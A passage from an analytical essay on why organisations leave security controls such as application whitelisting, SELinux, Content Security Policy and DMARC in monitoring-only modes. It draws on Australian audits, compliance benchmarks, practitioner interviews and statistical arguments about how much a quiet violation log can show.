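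The 2016–17 follow-up covered the tax office, the Department of Human Services and the Department of Immigration and Border Protection, which had absorbed the customs service. All three had assured a parliamentary committee that they would comply during 2016, but only Human Services did. Immigration let more than 1,400 users bypass its desktop whitelisting to give them more flexibility, so for them the whitelist was no more of a barrier than one in audit mode. According to ANAO, the department's cybersecurity branch knew of the risk and did nothing to compensate for it.

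The tax office's outside service providers had each chosen their own whitelisting technology, and some areas had none. The tax office and Immigration had each reported meeting three of the Top Four, but ANAO found that the tax office met two and Immigration one. Surveys in which organisations assess themselves may therefore overstate compliance.

The Treasury was the only one of three agencies to meet the Top Four in 2017–18. The National Archives had whitelisting on its desktops but not on its servers. ANAO says that Geoscience Australia did not have whitelisting "in place", which could mean either that the control was missing or that it only logged.

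More recent audits are less likely to settle the matter, because in 2020–21 ANAO deliberately published less technical detail after ASD advised that attackers use public information about weaknesses to choose their targets. *Essential Eight Compliance Made Practical* (2026), a blog post by the security company Qualysec, reports second-hand that 22% of participating federal agencies reached an overall maturity level of two or higher in 2025. The figure covers the "Essential Eight", the list into which ASD expanded the Top Four in 2017, so an agency may have missed that level for reasons unrelated to application control.

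The Australian audits provide one usable count, from 2013, when two of seven agencies were in audit mode. The count is too small and too old to give a rate for organisations in general. But it shows that agencies holding sensitive data could still be in audit mode months after the control became mandatory, and that an auditor's visit was enough to make them switch out of it.

### Whether logging passes an inspection

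An organisation has less reason to finish a rollout if it can pass an inspection with the control still in monitoring mode. The rule the inspector applies determines whether it can pass.

Under the Australian rules, application control left in audit mode should fail an assessment. ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2025) ranks a simulated attack on the control, such as an attempt to run a test program, as the best evidence an assessor can use. On a machine in audit mode, the program would run and the control would fail. However, assessors need the best evidence only "where reasonably practicable". An assessor who relied on weaker evidence might credit an organisation with a control that it had installed but never enforced.

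ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* lets an assessor record an outcome of "alternate control" when an organisation achieves the same objective by other means. Having staff read the audit log every day would be hard to defend as an alternate control, because the purpose of application control is to stop unapproved programs from running, and ANAO rejected log collection as a replacement in 2016.

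*ACSC Essential Eight*, a help page from the compliance software vendor Drata, tells customers not to leave application control in audit mode and says that auditors will check for block mode. It also says that auditors will expect organisations to collect and analyse the logs centrally.

Some widely used rules for SELinux are more lenient. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes benchmarks for configuring computers securely, with a basic Level 1 and a stricter Level 2. Tenable, whose scanner checks machines against these benchmarks, publishes the individual rules. A machine in permissive mode passes the Level 1 rule, *1.3.1.4 Ensure the SELinux mode is not disabled*, although the accompanying text includes advice, like Red Hat's, against using permissive mode on production systems. The same machine fails the Level 2 rule, *1.3.1.5 Ensure the SELinux mode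 is enforcing*.

The United States military's standard for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2023), is stricter. The inspector runs `getenforce`, which prints the current mode, and records a failure if the output is anything but "Enforcing". The inspector then checks the configuration file to make sure the machine will also start in enforcing mode. Together, these checks catch both temporary and permanent switches to permissive mode. Tenable's *1.298 RHEL-09-431010* lists the rule in category I, the most serious of the military's three categories.

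`getenforce` prints the system-wide SELinux mode. If an administrator has made only the web server's domain permissive, the command still prints "Enforcing" and the machine passes any check that relies on it. An inspector would have to list the permissive domains separately.

| Rule | Result for a control that only logs |
|---|---|
| Essential Eight, application control | Fails a practical test |
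| CIS Level 1, SELinux | Passes |
| CIS Level 2, SELinux | Fails |
| US military guide, SELinux | Fails, unless only single domains are permissive |

There is a reasonable case for letting permissive machines pass. Datadog's *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled*, a commercial monitoring rule that also passes them, notes that SELinux is difficult to enable later on a disabled system because labels are missing. A machine in permissive mode at least keeps its labels and produces a log, so the mode is a sensible first step for an organisation that has SELinux switched off everywhere.

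The rule doesn't require a move from permissive to enforcing mode, and software can set a system to permissive without anybody deciding to start a trial. Some compliance tools automatically repair the faults they find. ATO Pathways' *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled*, an entry in an online catalogue of such rules, explains that the automatic repair for a disabled system sets it to permissive. The entry says this is to avoid disruption and let the administrator assess the effects before switching to enforcing mode, which it strongly recommends.

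Suppose a company runs this tool on 500 servers and finds SELinux disabled on 80 of them. The tool edits the configuration files, and after a restart the 80 servers are permissive. Permissive mode satisfies the rule, so later scans won't flag these servers, and they will stay permissive unless an administrator remembers to go back to them. No one is responsible for moving them to enforcing mode, no date is set for doing so, and the compliance report doesn't show that they are still permissive.

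### Falling back, and getting back to enforcement

A machine can also return to monitoring mode after its owner has started enforcing. App Control has an option to fall back to audit mode because its list of permitted software must also include drivers, the programs that operate a computer's hardware.

If a manufacturer updates a disk driver and the policy doesn't cover the new version, App Control blocks the driver at the next start, and the computer may be unable to load Windows. With the option turned on, App Control puts the policy into audit mode instead, so Windows can load and the administrator can find the blocked driver in the log. This is far better than sending a technician to every affected desk, but the change applies to the whole policy. Until someone fixes the problem, an employee who opens a malicious attachment on that computer has no more protection from App Control than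 during the original trial.

The employee has no reason to report anything, since the computer starts and every program works. An inspector who reads only the policy file will think the policy is enforced, because the file doesn't contain the audit mode setting. Trying to run an unlisted program, as the Australian auditors did with the calculator, would reveal the problem immediately.

The difficulty with SELinux is returning to enforcing mode, because files can pick up the wrong labels while a system is permissive, as Red Hat's older documentation warns. An administrator might write a web page in her home directory and then move it to the website's folder, where it keeps its home-directory label. In enforcing mode, the web server can't read the file, so she notices that the page won't load and corrects the label. In permissive mode, the page loads normally, and the only sign of the mistake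 is a line in the log.

Other mistakes are possible only in permissive mode. A program can give a file a label that the policy would have blocked, or run in a domain it should not have been able to enter and create mislabeled files from there. After two years, a server may have a great many of these files. If the administrator then turns on enforcement, programs that had been working can fail all at once, and to their users it will look as if SELinux broke the server.

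Red Hat's remedy is to relabel the files before returning to enforcement. The administrator runs `fixfiles -F onboot`, and at the next restart the system resets each file's label to the one the policy specifies for its location. On a server with large disks this can take a long time, during which nobody can use the server. The policy must also specify the right label for every location, so if the company keeps its website in an unusual folder, the administrator must first add that folder to the policy. Otherwise, the relabelling will give the pages a label that stops the web server from reading them.

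The longer a machine stays in permissive mode, the more work it may take to enforce the policy again, even if nobody installs new software, and each delay makes the next easier to justify.

### A request to stay permissive

None of these rules and procedures shows how many Linux machines are permissive. A benchmark sets out how a machine should be configured and doesn't count the machines that comply. Companies that scan computers for many customers could count permissive machines, but they would need to record each machine's mode, because permissive and enforcing machines both pass the CIS Level 1 rule.

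A request in Red Hat's public issue tracker, *Required clarity on SE Linux Enforcing Vs Permissive*, shows how a team can come to want permissive mode permanently. It was written on behalf of a team at IBM that runs customers' software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. SELinux kept denying these programs basic operations, such as reading and writing files or starting processes in another domain. The team had used `setenforce 0` to make the system permissive while it looked for the cause.

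The usual next step would be to write custom rules that allow the legitimate operations, but the team considered this unworkable. Each customer's software uses different files, so the rules would need regular updates. The team also couldn't easily install new rules on a running machine, because it had locked down its systems with restricted remote login and a fixed system image. It therefore asked whether it could use permissive mode on these systems.

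The lockdown presumably keeps intruders from changing the system, but it also keeps the team from correcting the SELinux policy. Running without SELinux enforcement would be defensible if the lockdown could contain an attacker who takes over one customer's program, but the request doesn't include that argument. It also doesn't mention the narrower alternative of making only the affected domains permissive.

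The problem may have been smaller than it looked, because some of the ten example denials in the request may have been consequences of others, as can happen in a permissive log. A few rules might have removed several at once. Red Hat's tracker shows the request as closed with the label "Can't Do", but that status does not establish whether the team stayed in permissive mode.

This is a single request, so it can't show how common the problem is. But any company that runs other people's software is likely to face something similar. Its log may never be free of denials, since any new customer program can cause more.

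## What administrators and developers say about not enforcing

The IBM request gives one team's reasons for wanting to stop enforcing SELinux. Researchers have asked web developers, website operators and email administrators about similar decisions, and a few practitioners have publicly argued for long periods of monitoring. The researchers' samples are small, and only the email researchers asked directly why organisations that adopt a control so often choose a lax setting.

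### Whom the researchers reached

In 2021 Sebastian Roth, lead author of the Internet Archive study, and four colleagues published "12 Angry Developers", based on interviews with 12 web developers. The 12 were hard to find, according to Roth's doctoral thesis, *How to Deploy Security Mechanisms Online (Consistently)* (2023). Emails to the registered contacts of popular sites with a Content Security Policy and phone calls to web development companies brought no participants. A LinkedIn advertisement brought 11 sign-ups, 10 of them apparently from bots. Judging by the timing, 11 of the 12 participants came through the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that promotes web security. Developers who follow such a group probably care more about security than most, although only half of the 12 had taken security courses.

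Each developer spent about 45 minutes answering questions about their work, the attacks a Content Security Policy can stop and the obstacles they had faced. They then had another 45 minutes to write a policy for a small note-taking site while explaining their choices aloud. Roth had deliberately built the site with inline scripts, event handlers and libraries from other companies.

Roth and colleagues' 2020 study heard from more people, but on a narrower subject. In June 2019 they emailed 2,699 sites that controlled framing with an older header, X-Frame-Options, but used it in a way that left gaps in some browsers. The email recommended the one-line framing rule in Content Security Policy and asked why the site wasn't using it. Most of the emails bounced, but the researchers received non-automatic replies from 117 sites, and 39 operators later filled in a short survey. Another 20 people answered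 the same survey after the researchers gave a talk at an OWASP conference. The email didn't ask about report-only mode or restricting scripts, so operators who mentioned failed attempts at either did so unprompted.

Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, contacted the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine took part. Seven answered open questions in writing, and two from the same university gave interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers could check the public records of eight of the nine mail services and found that only three published a DMARC record. Most of the nine therefore had no p=none record of their own to explain, and were discussing why they or others hadn't adopted DMARC.

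Low response is normal in this kind of research. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), a study of unapproved technology in schools and universities, also reports that its researchers couldn't recruit many system administrators through online survey platforms.

The reasons that people gave fall into six groups:

| Reason | Web developers (Roth) | Website operators (Roth and colleagues) | Email administrators (Hu and colleagues) |
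|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of false blocks | Three of 12 said many companies put a working site before security | Several of the published replies | Two of nine |
| Outside code and services that keep changing | Four of 12 | One of the published replies | One of nine |
| Work of setting up and upkeep | Ten of 12 named time or money, four named upkeep | 24 of 117 called the policy too complex | One of nine |
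| No clear owner | Separate development teams listed as an obstacle, without a count | None reported | Four of nine |
| Doubt about the benefit | None reported | Rare: 29 of 31 thought the control could help | Five of nine |
| Belief that logging already helps | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Each count includes only the participants who raised that point themselves. They had no list of reasons to choose from, so a developer who didn't mention upkeep may still have found it a burden.

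### Fear of breaking something

One operator who replied to Roth and colleagues said that reading about other people's attempts at a full Content Security Policy was "just scary". Another worried about accidentally breaking a connection with the organisation's other systems or with an outside tool, and thought this risk outweighed the benefit. The 24 operators who called the policy too complex all said they had tried to restrict content themselves and had then postponed the work or given up.

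"Too complex" is also an easy answer to give a researcher who has just pointed out a gap in your site's security. We can partly check what operators said against what they did next. Of the 117 sites that replied, 62 said they would add the framing rule shortly. Eight days after the first emails, 14 of the sites that had replied had taken action. That is a short time, but long enough to add one line. Meanwhile, 25 other sites with no known link to anyone who had replied also added the rule, so the replies are a poor guide to who was willing to act.

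In the follow-up survey, 31 of the 39 operators already knew about Content Security Policy. When asked whether their site would work immediately under a policy that banned inline scripts, event handlers and `eval`, 23 said no, six didn't know and two said yes. These answers support the fear of false blocks, but they describe sites that haven't yet been through a trial. The people at the OWASP conference were more confident. Nine of the 18 who thought Content Security Policy worthwhile said their site could run a secure policy.

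A developer interviewed by Roth described a shop that loads a payment service on only one page, which whoever writes the policy may forget. Once the policy is enforced, the home page still works, and the shop discovers the mistake only when customers can't pay. Report-only mode would reveal the mistake as soon as one customer reached the payment page, so the example is a good reason to run a trial but only a weak reason to stay in report-only mode permanently.

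For email, the evidence for this fear comes mainly from an administrator at an advertising service, who told Hu and colleagues that "Domains may fear that they've forgotten something" and that other providers may then reject their mail. This administrator was explaining how other people behave, and the service already published a DMARC record. An administrator at a university department, whose own domain had no DMARC record, likewise spoke of big businesses that were still testing DMARC to see whether it would work for them. Both explanations are plausible and come from people who know the field, but neither is a first-hand account of holding back for fear of losing mail.

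### Outside code and the work of upkeep

Four of the 12 developers complained to Roth that even when their own code met a strict policy, an advertising service or an outside library forced them to loosen the policy. Six had trouble with the framework they had built their site on, or with its plug-ins. Five mentioned old code as a problem, because teams usually build a site first and try to add a policy later.

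A finished policy still needs maintenance because every new feature may need a new entry. Some developers had considered one policy for the whole site, which becomes long and hard to maintain, and others a separate policy for each page, which means keeping many short policies up to date. Half of the 12 developers admitted that security often comes second during development. When a team then finds old inline scripts, it adds `unsafe-inline` because rewriting the pages would take too much work.

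These pressures better explain why developers write loose policies than why they leave policies in monitoring mode permanently. A developer who adds `unsafe-inline` can enforce the policy the same day, and the header counts show that most sites with a script policy enforce one that includes `unsafe-inline`.

The interviews also help explain why so few sites use report-only mode. Nine of the 12 developers said they start with a strict policy and work through the errors it produces. Six of those nine enforce the policy from the start, and three put it in report-only mode. The browser's developer console shows the errors immediately, so a developer can fix much of the policy without waiting for reports from visitors. Roth doesn't say whether the six worked on the live site, but they seem more likely to have used a private copy. Four developers used report-only mode to test a policy on a live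 site.

The developers who did collect reports from visitors found them troublesome. Browser extensions insert their own code into pages, and the browser reports this code as a violation even though it isn't the site's. Five developers complained about these false reports, and four of them also said that reports don't show precisely enough where in the code the problem is. On a busy site, reports can also arrive faster than anyone can sort them. One developer knew of a team whose faulty policy produced hundreds of errors per page and overloaded its own reporting server.

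Developers mentioned inline scripts in the interviews, but most of the trouble with event handlers came up only in the coding task, when they had to write a policy. One of them tried to approve an event handler with a nonce, as he would have done for an inline script, but the browser didn't accept it. If Roth had only interviewed developers, this obstacle would have looked minor, though it was common in the archived pages.

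Published interviews with administrators of Windows application control are hard to find, but these administrators seem to face similar work. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Is Windows Defender Application Control really practical to maintain compared to AppLocker?*, Adiya (2026) complained that application updates had broken policies during testing and that maintaining the rules took too much time.

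### Nobody in charge, and little to gain

A university administrator told Hu and colleagues that departments in large institutions often buy email marketing tools without telling central IT. The administrator said that finding all of these tools before enforcing a strict DMARC policy, and setting up rules to prevent new ones, is "more work than many admins have time for".

Suppose a university's alumni office uses an outside company to send its newsletter. The IT office controls the DMARC record but doesn't know about the newsletter, and the alumni office has probably never heard of DMARC. If the IT office switches to p=reject, the alumni office loses its mailing and the IT office gets blamed. At p=none, neither office has a problem or a reason to contact the other. Three other administrators didn't fully control the DNS records where a DMARC policy has to appear, so they would have needed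 an outside provider or another department to change it.

Doubt about the benefit was the most common reason the email administrators gave, and the way their own systems are set up supports it. Publishing a strict DMARC policy mainly protects people who receive forged mail, and most of them are customers of other email services. An administrator at another university said that an email provider has little motive to publish such records but a strong motive to check those of other domains. Seven of the eight services that Hu and his co-authors could examine ran SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains. This is firmer evidence than most of what people said in these studies, because the researchers measured the behaviour separately.

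The administrator at the advertising service added that a strict policy often has little effect. When a genuine message fails the check, the receiving office may find it easier to retrieve the message from the spam folder than to ask the sender to correct a faulty record. The more often receivers make such exceptions, the less a domain owner gains by moving beyond p=none. These comments date from 2017, when two of the nine also said that a domain suffered no penalty for publishing no record.

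Website operators rarely expressed such doubts, but those who think a control is useful may have adopted it for another reason. Four of the 12 developers told Roth that they had added a policy because a consultant or a penetration test (a simulated attack that a company orders on its own systems) had recommended one. Roth also notes that some online security scanners check only whether the header is present. A developer who wants a clean result may therefore get one with a policy that blocks almost nothing.

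### The case for monitoring longer

No participant in these studies said that logging was enough protection. Four Australian agencies came closest when they told government auditors that they trained and monitored their system administrators instead of restricting which programs the administrators could run. Practitioners who defend long monitoring periods usually argue that a longer trial produces a better policy.

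*TOMOYO Linux* (2026), a paper on another access-control system for Linux, makes this argument most simply: the longer the period of observation, the less likely the policy is to omit something. TOMOYO has a learning mode that builds the policy by recording what programs do, before the usual steps of permissive mode and enforcement. A company that watches its payroll server from March to June, for example, won't see the program that prepares the annual tax statements in January. The paper leaves it to the administrator to decide when to enforce, but suggests saving time by running any available test programs so that each application goes through all its functions. The company could run the tax program on a test copy of the server in June.

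Similar reasoning appears in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a gateway through which a company's staff send requests to AI models from several suppliers. New usage controls first run in "shadow mode", where users and administrators can see how much of a limit they have used but the gateway blocks nothing. Limits count all usage in the current period, including usage from before the limit was switched on. If an administrator introduces a monthly limit on the 20th, a team that has already exceeded it could lose access at once. Shadow mode prevents that surprise and lasts until administrators understand the control's effect, but the paper sets no deadline for this.

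Marcin Policht, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, went further in his answer to Adiya in May 2026. He recommended leaving some of an organisation's computers in audit mode for longer and writing rules from the log, instead of waiting for enforcement to break something. He also recommended that most rules trust a program's publisher, because a rule based on a file's hash stops working whenever the file changes, and that scripts update the policies automatically. An organisation that only extends audit mode will still have the same upkeep. This is one person's advice, and he gives no figures for how it worked out. His answer doesn't support leaving every machine in audit mode indefinitely, but he doesn't say what should end the longer period.

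Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable*, an undated post by a blogger who had long defended SELinux, argues for permissive mode as a permanent setting. Within two weeks, the blogger writes, SELinux had stopped one system from starting and made a mail server send subscribers an empty newsletter. It then locked the blogger out of a laptop after an upgrade to a test version of Fedora, a Linux system whose developers also write its SELinux policy. The blogger hadn't written the policy, couldn't easily read it and got no warning when it changed. A careful trial wouldn't have helped much, because an update can break a policy that has worked for years.

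The blogger concludes at one point that permissive mode is probably best, but ends the post by advising readers to leave SELinux on and turn it off if it gets in the way. Either way, the blogger expects little from the log, having complained that its messages are too vague to act on.

### People who don't know that a control is off

Everyone quoted so far knew, or thought they knew, how their control was set. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) tested what happens when people set up the controls themselves. They recruited 46 people, mainly computing students and members of a Linux group and a security association, and 39 finished. Each participant tried to confine a web browser and a Tetris game that secretly behaved like malicious software. They did this with SELinux, AppArmor (a Linux control that identifies files by location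 instead of by label) and FBAC-LSM, which one of the researchers had built.

Videos had explained to the participants that a policy can be either enforced or not. These are the combined results for the two programs:

| System | Attempts counted | No policy | Policy left unenforced | Policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | 40 | 27 | 4 | 9 |
| AppArmor | 76 | 10 | 14 | 52 |
| FBAC-LSM | 78 | 11 | 0 | 67 |

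People left 18 of the 79 SELinux and AppArmor policies they created, or 23%, in a mode that blocks nothing. Schreuders and colleagues think that many of them may not have realised it. This is plausible because SELinux's policy generator produced a permissive policy, which the user had to edit by hand in a text file to enforce. AppArmor's tool could also leave a policy unenforced, depending on how somebody used it. *Towards usable application-oriented access controls* (2012), a companion paper on the participants' opinions, starts from the observation that setting up such controls is often beyond the expertise of their users.

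The comparison with FBAC-LSM may be biased because its inventor helped run the test. The SELinux figures are also weak because existing rules on the test machines prevented 22 participants from writing a policy for the game. The experiment covered only a few hours with software from around 2009, so it can't show how many professional administrators make the same mistake.

The study does show that people without much experience have reason to fear false blocks. Of the 25 AppArmor policies that participants enforced on the browser, only 14 let it run at all, as did only three of the seven SELinux policies. Seven of the SELinux test machines froze during start-up, apparently because of rules participants had written.

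Studies that recruit volunteers will mostly reach people who remember making a decision, and will include few stalled rollouts. Someone who believes that a policy is blocking attacks can't explain why it isn't, and an email about a trial will go unanswered if the recipient forgot about it three years ago. Researchers could find more of these cases by starting from the settings. For example, they could pick domains that have been at p=none for several years and ask each owner what the policy currently does before asking why.

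## Why a violation log rarely settles the decision to enforce

The published instructions for these controls rely on the log eventually showing whether enforcement is safe. Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014), in *Why Is CSP Failing?*, tested this on four of their own websites. They collected more than seven million violation reports, but most of the policy entries they derived from those reports were wrong, and new wrong entries kept appearing.

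### Four websites in report-only mode

Two of the sites were personal pages, one belonged to an institution and one was a popular online analysis service. In early 2014 the researchers gave each site a report-only Content Security Policy that allowed nothing, so visitors' browsers reported everything they loaded that the policy covered. The researchers then added a policy entry to permit each distinct violation, as a site owner building a policy from the log might. Because they ran the sites, they could check by hand which entries matched content the sites actually used.

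| Site | Reports | Policy entries produced | Entries for the site's own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal page A | 1,100 | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Personal page B | 21,800 | 221 | 14 (6%) |
| Institution | 48,000 | 226 | 38 (17%) |
| Analysis service | 7.1 million | 1,113 | 22 (2%) |

Page A contained no scripts, but the policy built from its reports allowed inline scripts, `eval` and scripts from five outside hosts, one of which supplied a price-comparison tool.

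Most of the wrong entries seemed to come from software on the visitors' side. Ad blockers, shopping toolbars and a virus scanner had inserted code into the pages, and a mobile internet provider had apparently inserted an image. The researchers filtered out reports whose addresses clearly belonged to a browser extension, but this removed fewer than 5% of the wrong entries. Many extensions load the same common libraries as ordinary websites, so the address alone doesn't show whether the website or an extension requested the file.

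Counting reports didn't separate the two kinds either. On the analysis service, browsers sent more than 22,000 reports about the price-comparison script, but only 9,000 about a connection that the site's own progress meter needed. An owner who allowed only the most frequently reported entries could have allowed the script and blocked the meter's connection. An attacker can also send forged reports to make a hostile address look common.

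A longer trial would have had limited benefit. On page B, nearly all the valid entries appeared within two days, but the last, for an embedded YouTube video, took about two weeks. New wrong entries kept arriving at a fairly steady rate. After the first few days, the owner was mostly collecting entries to check and reject, with an occasional valid one.

To exclude visitors' software, Weissbacher and colleagues also crawled each site with a clean automated browser, following up to 500 links. The crawl found a hidden part of page B that a person browsing by hand had missed, but on the analysis service it missed something that loaded only when a user submitted content. They then crawled some large sites five times. The first crawl of the BBC's site produced 285 policy entries, and the next four added 34, 61, 13 and 53. CNN's site started at 116 and gained only four, two, one and one. Twitter's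 policy did not change.

The BBC and CNN news sites carried similar amounts of advertising. The BBC loaded its advertisements directly into the page, where each could bring in new hosts, while CNN put them in a frame, an embedded page that the main page's policy doesn't cover. However long the trial ran, the BBC would not have got a stable list of hosts without changing how it displayed advertisements.

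In the experiment, the researchers made the log harder to interpret by starting with a policy that allowed nothing. An owner who drafts the policy from knowledge of the site has fewer entries to judge. Browsers have also changed since 2014, although some of the developers Roth interviewed years later still complained about reports caused by extensions.

The researchers' weekly crawls are weaker evidence. Over 16 months, they saw only one of the 10,000 most popular sites, the Norwegian financial site dnb.no, move from report-only mode to enforcement. Its enforced policy listed 74 sources and allowed both inline scripts and `eval`. The researchers took the lack of other cases as a sign that owners can't easily derive rules from reports. But their final crawl found only 35 sites in report-only mode among the top million, so few sites could have made the switch.

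### What a quiet log can establish

Even if the log stops showing new violations from legitimate activity, an administrator still needs to know how many false blocks to expect after enforcement. Medicine has a simple rule for this kind of problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that an operation with no complications in n patients may still have a complication rate as high as 3/n.

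The rule follows from a short calculation. If each of n independent cases has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n cases with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% bound.

None of the statisticians cited here applies the rule to violation logs, but it extends to them easily. If 100,000 program launches produce no new violation by a legitimate program, the true rate could still be about three false blocks per 100,000 launches. A company with 2,000 computers that each start 50 programs a day reaches that number of launches in one day, so after one clean day of monitoring, enforcement could still cause about three false blocks a day. To rule out more than one false block a month at the same level of confidence, the company needs three clean months.

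The true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the same rule, warns that the rule is pessimistic, and becomes more so when people combine several of its bounds. Suppose ten departments each record 10,000 clean launches. Adding their separate bounds gives at most 30 false blocks per 100,000 launches, while treating the launches as one record gives at most three.

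The rule also applies only to launches that the administrator did not use to write the policy. If she allows every legitimate program in the log, the log will contain no remaining false blocks even if the policy is poor, so she has to start counting again after her last change.

The Good-Turing estimate avoids this restart. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and Irving Good developed it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and ecologists use the same kind of estimate to judge how many species they have yet to see. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the calculation as removing each observation in turn and checking whether the same item appears anywhere else in the sample. If it doesn't, that observation would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. The estimate is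 the share of observations that would have been surprises.

If 40 programs appear exactly once in a log of 100,000 launches, the estimated share of future launches from programs that aren't in the log is 40/100,000, or 0.04%. That means about 40 of the next 100,000 launches should come from such programs. A policy that lists every allowed program by its hash would block all 40. Rules that trust a publisher would let some of them through, and a few might be programs the company is happy to block.

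Both formulas use the total number of launches, so an administrator whose log leaves out permitted programs, as App Control's does by default, can't calculate either figure.

### Yearly jobs and software updates

The rule of three assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The usual form of the Good-Turing estimate makes the same assumption, but a company's computers don't behave independently of one another.

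A payroll server might run its tax program only in January. A log kept from March to June could contain a million launches without a violation, which would give an upper bound of three in a million on the violation rate. But the tax program had no chance of running in those months, and it is almost certain to run in January. Collecting more launches before the end of June doesn't help, because the log would still not cover January.

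Software updates cause the opposite pattern, with long runs of the same file. Suppose the company's policy identifies its web browser by hash, and the manufacturer releases a new version every month. Each version appears in the log tens of thousands of times, so none counts as a program seen once, and the browser adds nothing to the Good-Turing estimate. But on the morning of the next update, 2,000 computers try to start a file that isn't in the policy.

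Pananjady and colleagues show how large this error can get. They consider a sequence in which each item usually repeats the last one but, with probability p, is drawn at random from a very large set. If p is 1%, the set has a million items and the sample has 10,000 observations, then the sample contains only about 100 different items. The next random draw would almost certainly be an item not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance averages 1% or less, because nearly every item in the sample appears more than once.

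More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. In *Next-token functional estimation*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) simulated a repetitive sequence and found that the estimate's error stayed about the same as the sample grew. The remedy in both that paper and *Just Wing It* is to ignore a window of neighbouring observations when checking whether an item appears elsewhere. With the *Just Wing It* method and a window longer than a month, each monthly browser version would count as new.

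This works for a pattern that repeats many times in the log, such as monthly updates over two years. To learn about yearly jobs this way, the company would need many years of records, and by then it would have replaced much of its software. Asking the payroll office what it runs in January is quicker.

Updates also keep a policy that was correct at the end of the trial from staying correct. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) describes how website policies go out of date as scripts change, and the repeated crawls of the BBC's site support this. An administrator who waits for proof that enforcement will never cause a false block won't get it from any log.

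### Attacks among harmless entries

The decision to enforce also depends on how many attacks the control would stop, which is even harder to learn from a violation log. Attacks are rare, so a reader has to pick them out from a much larger number of harmless violations.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed a small computer installation with a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt left traces in about ten records, so he grouped the records into tens. That gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

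Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events. On an average day, it raises two true alarms and one false one, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for the same two intrusions. Only about 2% of its alarms are then real, even though it still catches every intrusion.

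Axelsson believed that at this point nobody would care when the alarm went off. He gave no measurements of how security staff behave, and his intrusion numbers were assumptions. His arithmetic still holds for any control that records far more harmless violations than attacks.

In Weissbacher and colleagues' experiment, the analysis service received about 348,500 reports on a median day. Around 4% of all its reports led to wrong policy entries, which would be about 14,000 a day. If the owners had written a perfect policy and left it in report-only mode, reports like these would still have arrived. If an attacker's script then reached ten visitors in a day, it would have added ten reports to the 14,000.

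If an owner groups reports by address, a new hostile host would appear as one new line in the log instead of ten reports among thousands, which makes the task easier than Axelsson's calculation suggests. But the researchers found 1,091 wrong entries on the analysis service, so even the grouped list was long. Grouping failed completely for inline scripts because up-to-date browsers in 2014 left the blocked-address field empty, so an attacker's inline script would have looked the same as one inserted by an ad blocker.

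The researchers saw no obviously malicious activity on their sites. A log like that tends to make the case for enforcement look weaker than it is, because it contains many examples of what blocking would disrupt and no confirmed attack that blocking would stop. By the rule of three, however, a year without an attack is still compatible with a rate of up to three a year. This assumes that attacks arrive independently and that someone would have recognised one in the log.

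### The costs that the log leaves out

Even perfect counts would not settle the decision, because the administrator also has to estimate how much each event would cost. In an invented example, the company with 2,000 computers expects three false blocks a day, and each wastes $50 of somebody's time. That comes to $33,000 a year over 220 working days. Application control would prevent a break-in costing $2 million. If the chance of that break-in is 1% a year, enforcement saves an average of $20,000 a year, which is less than the false blocks cost. If the chance is 5%, the average saving is $100,000 a year, and enforcement is clearly worth it.

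A log with no attacks in it is compatible with both a lower and a higher chance of attack. The company has to estimate that chance from other evidence, such as attacks on similar companies, and people who have read the same log can reasonably disagree about the estimate.

The person who decides may also weigh these risks differently from the company. If a false block stops the payroll run the day after enforcement begins, everybody knows who made the change. If an attacker breaks in after three years of monitoring, nobody can point to a change made on a particular day, and the blame is spread among the employee who opened the attachment, the supplier of the faulty software and several managers who never asked about the setting. Customers whose data the attacker copied also bear part of the loss.

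In the example with a 5% chance of a break-in, the administrator might expect to take all the blame for false blocks but only a tenth of the blame for a break-in. To her, enforcement would then mean $33,000 worth of trouble to avoid $10,000 worth, so she would leave the control in audit mode. Her choice would be sensible given how the company assigns blame, but it would cost the company an average of $67,000 a year. She would prefer to enforce only if her share of the blame for a break-in rose above about a third.

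Direct evidence for this imbalance is thin. Weissbacher and colleagues spoke to security engineers at three websites, two of them among the 200 most popular. The engineers worried that a secure site that doesn't work can harm a business more than an occasional cross-site scripting attack. They may have been judging the company's interests accurately rather than protecting themselves. Roth, in an article from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, says that outside suppliers often have no interest in rewriting code so that a customer can use a strict policy. The imbalance is easier to see there, because the supplier would do the work and the customer would get the protection.

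The Australian agencies that moved out of audit mode after auditors found them using it also fit this account. Auditors name the agency that failed to enforce, so leaving the setting alone becomes risky for the agency too. But the agencies may equally have forgotten about the setting until the auditors reminded them.

### Putting off a switch that is worth making

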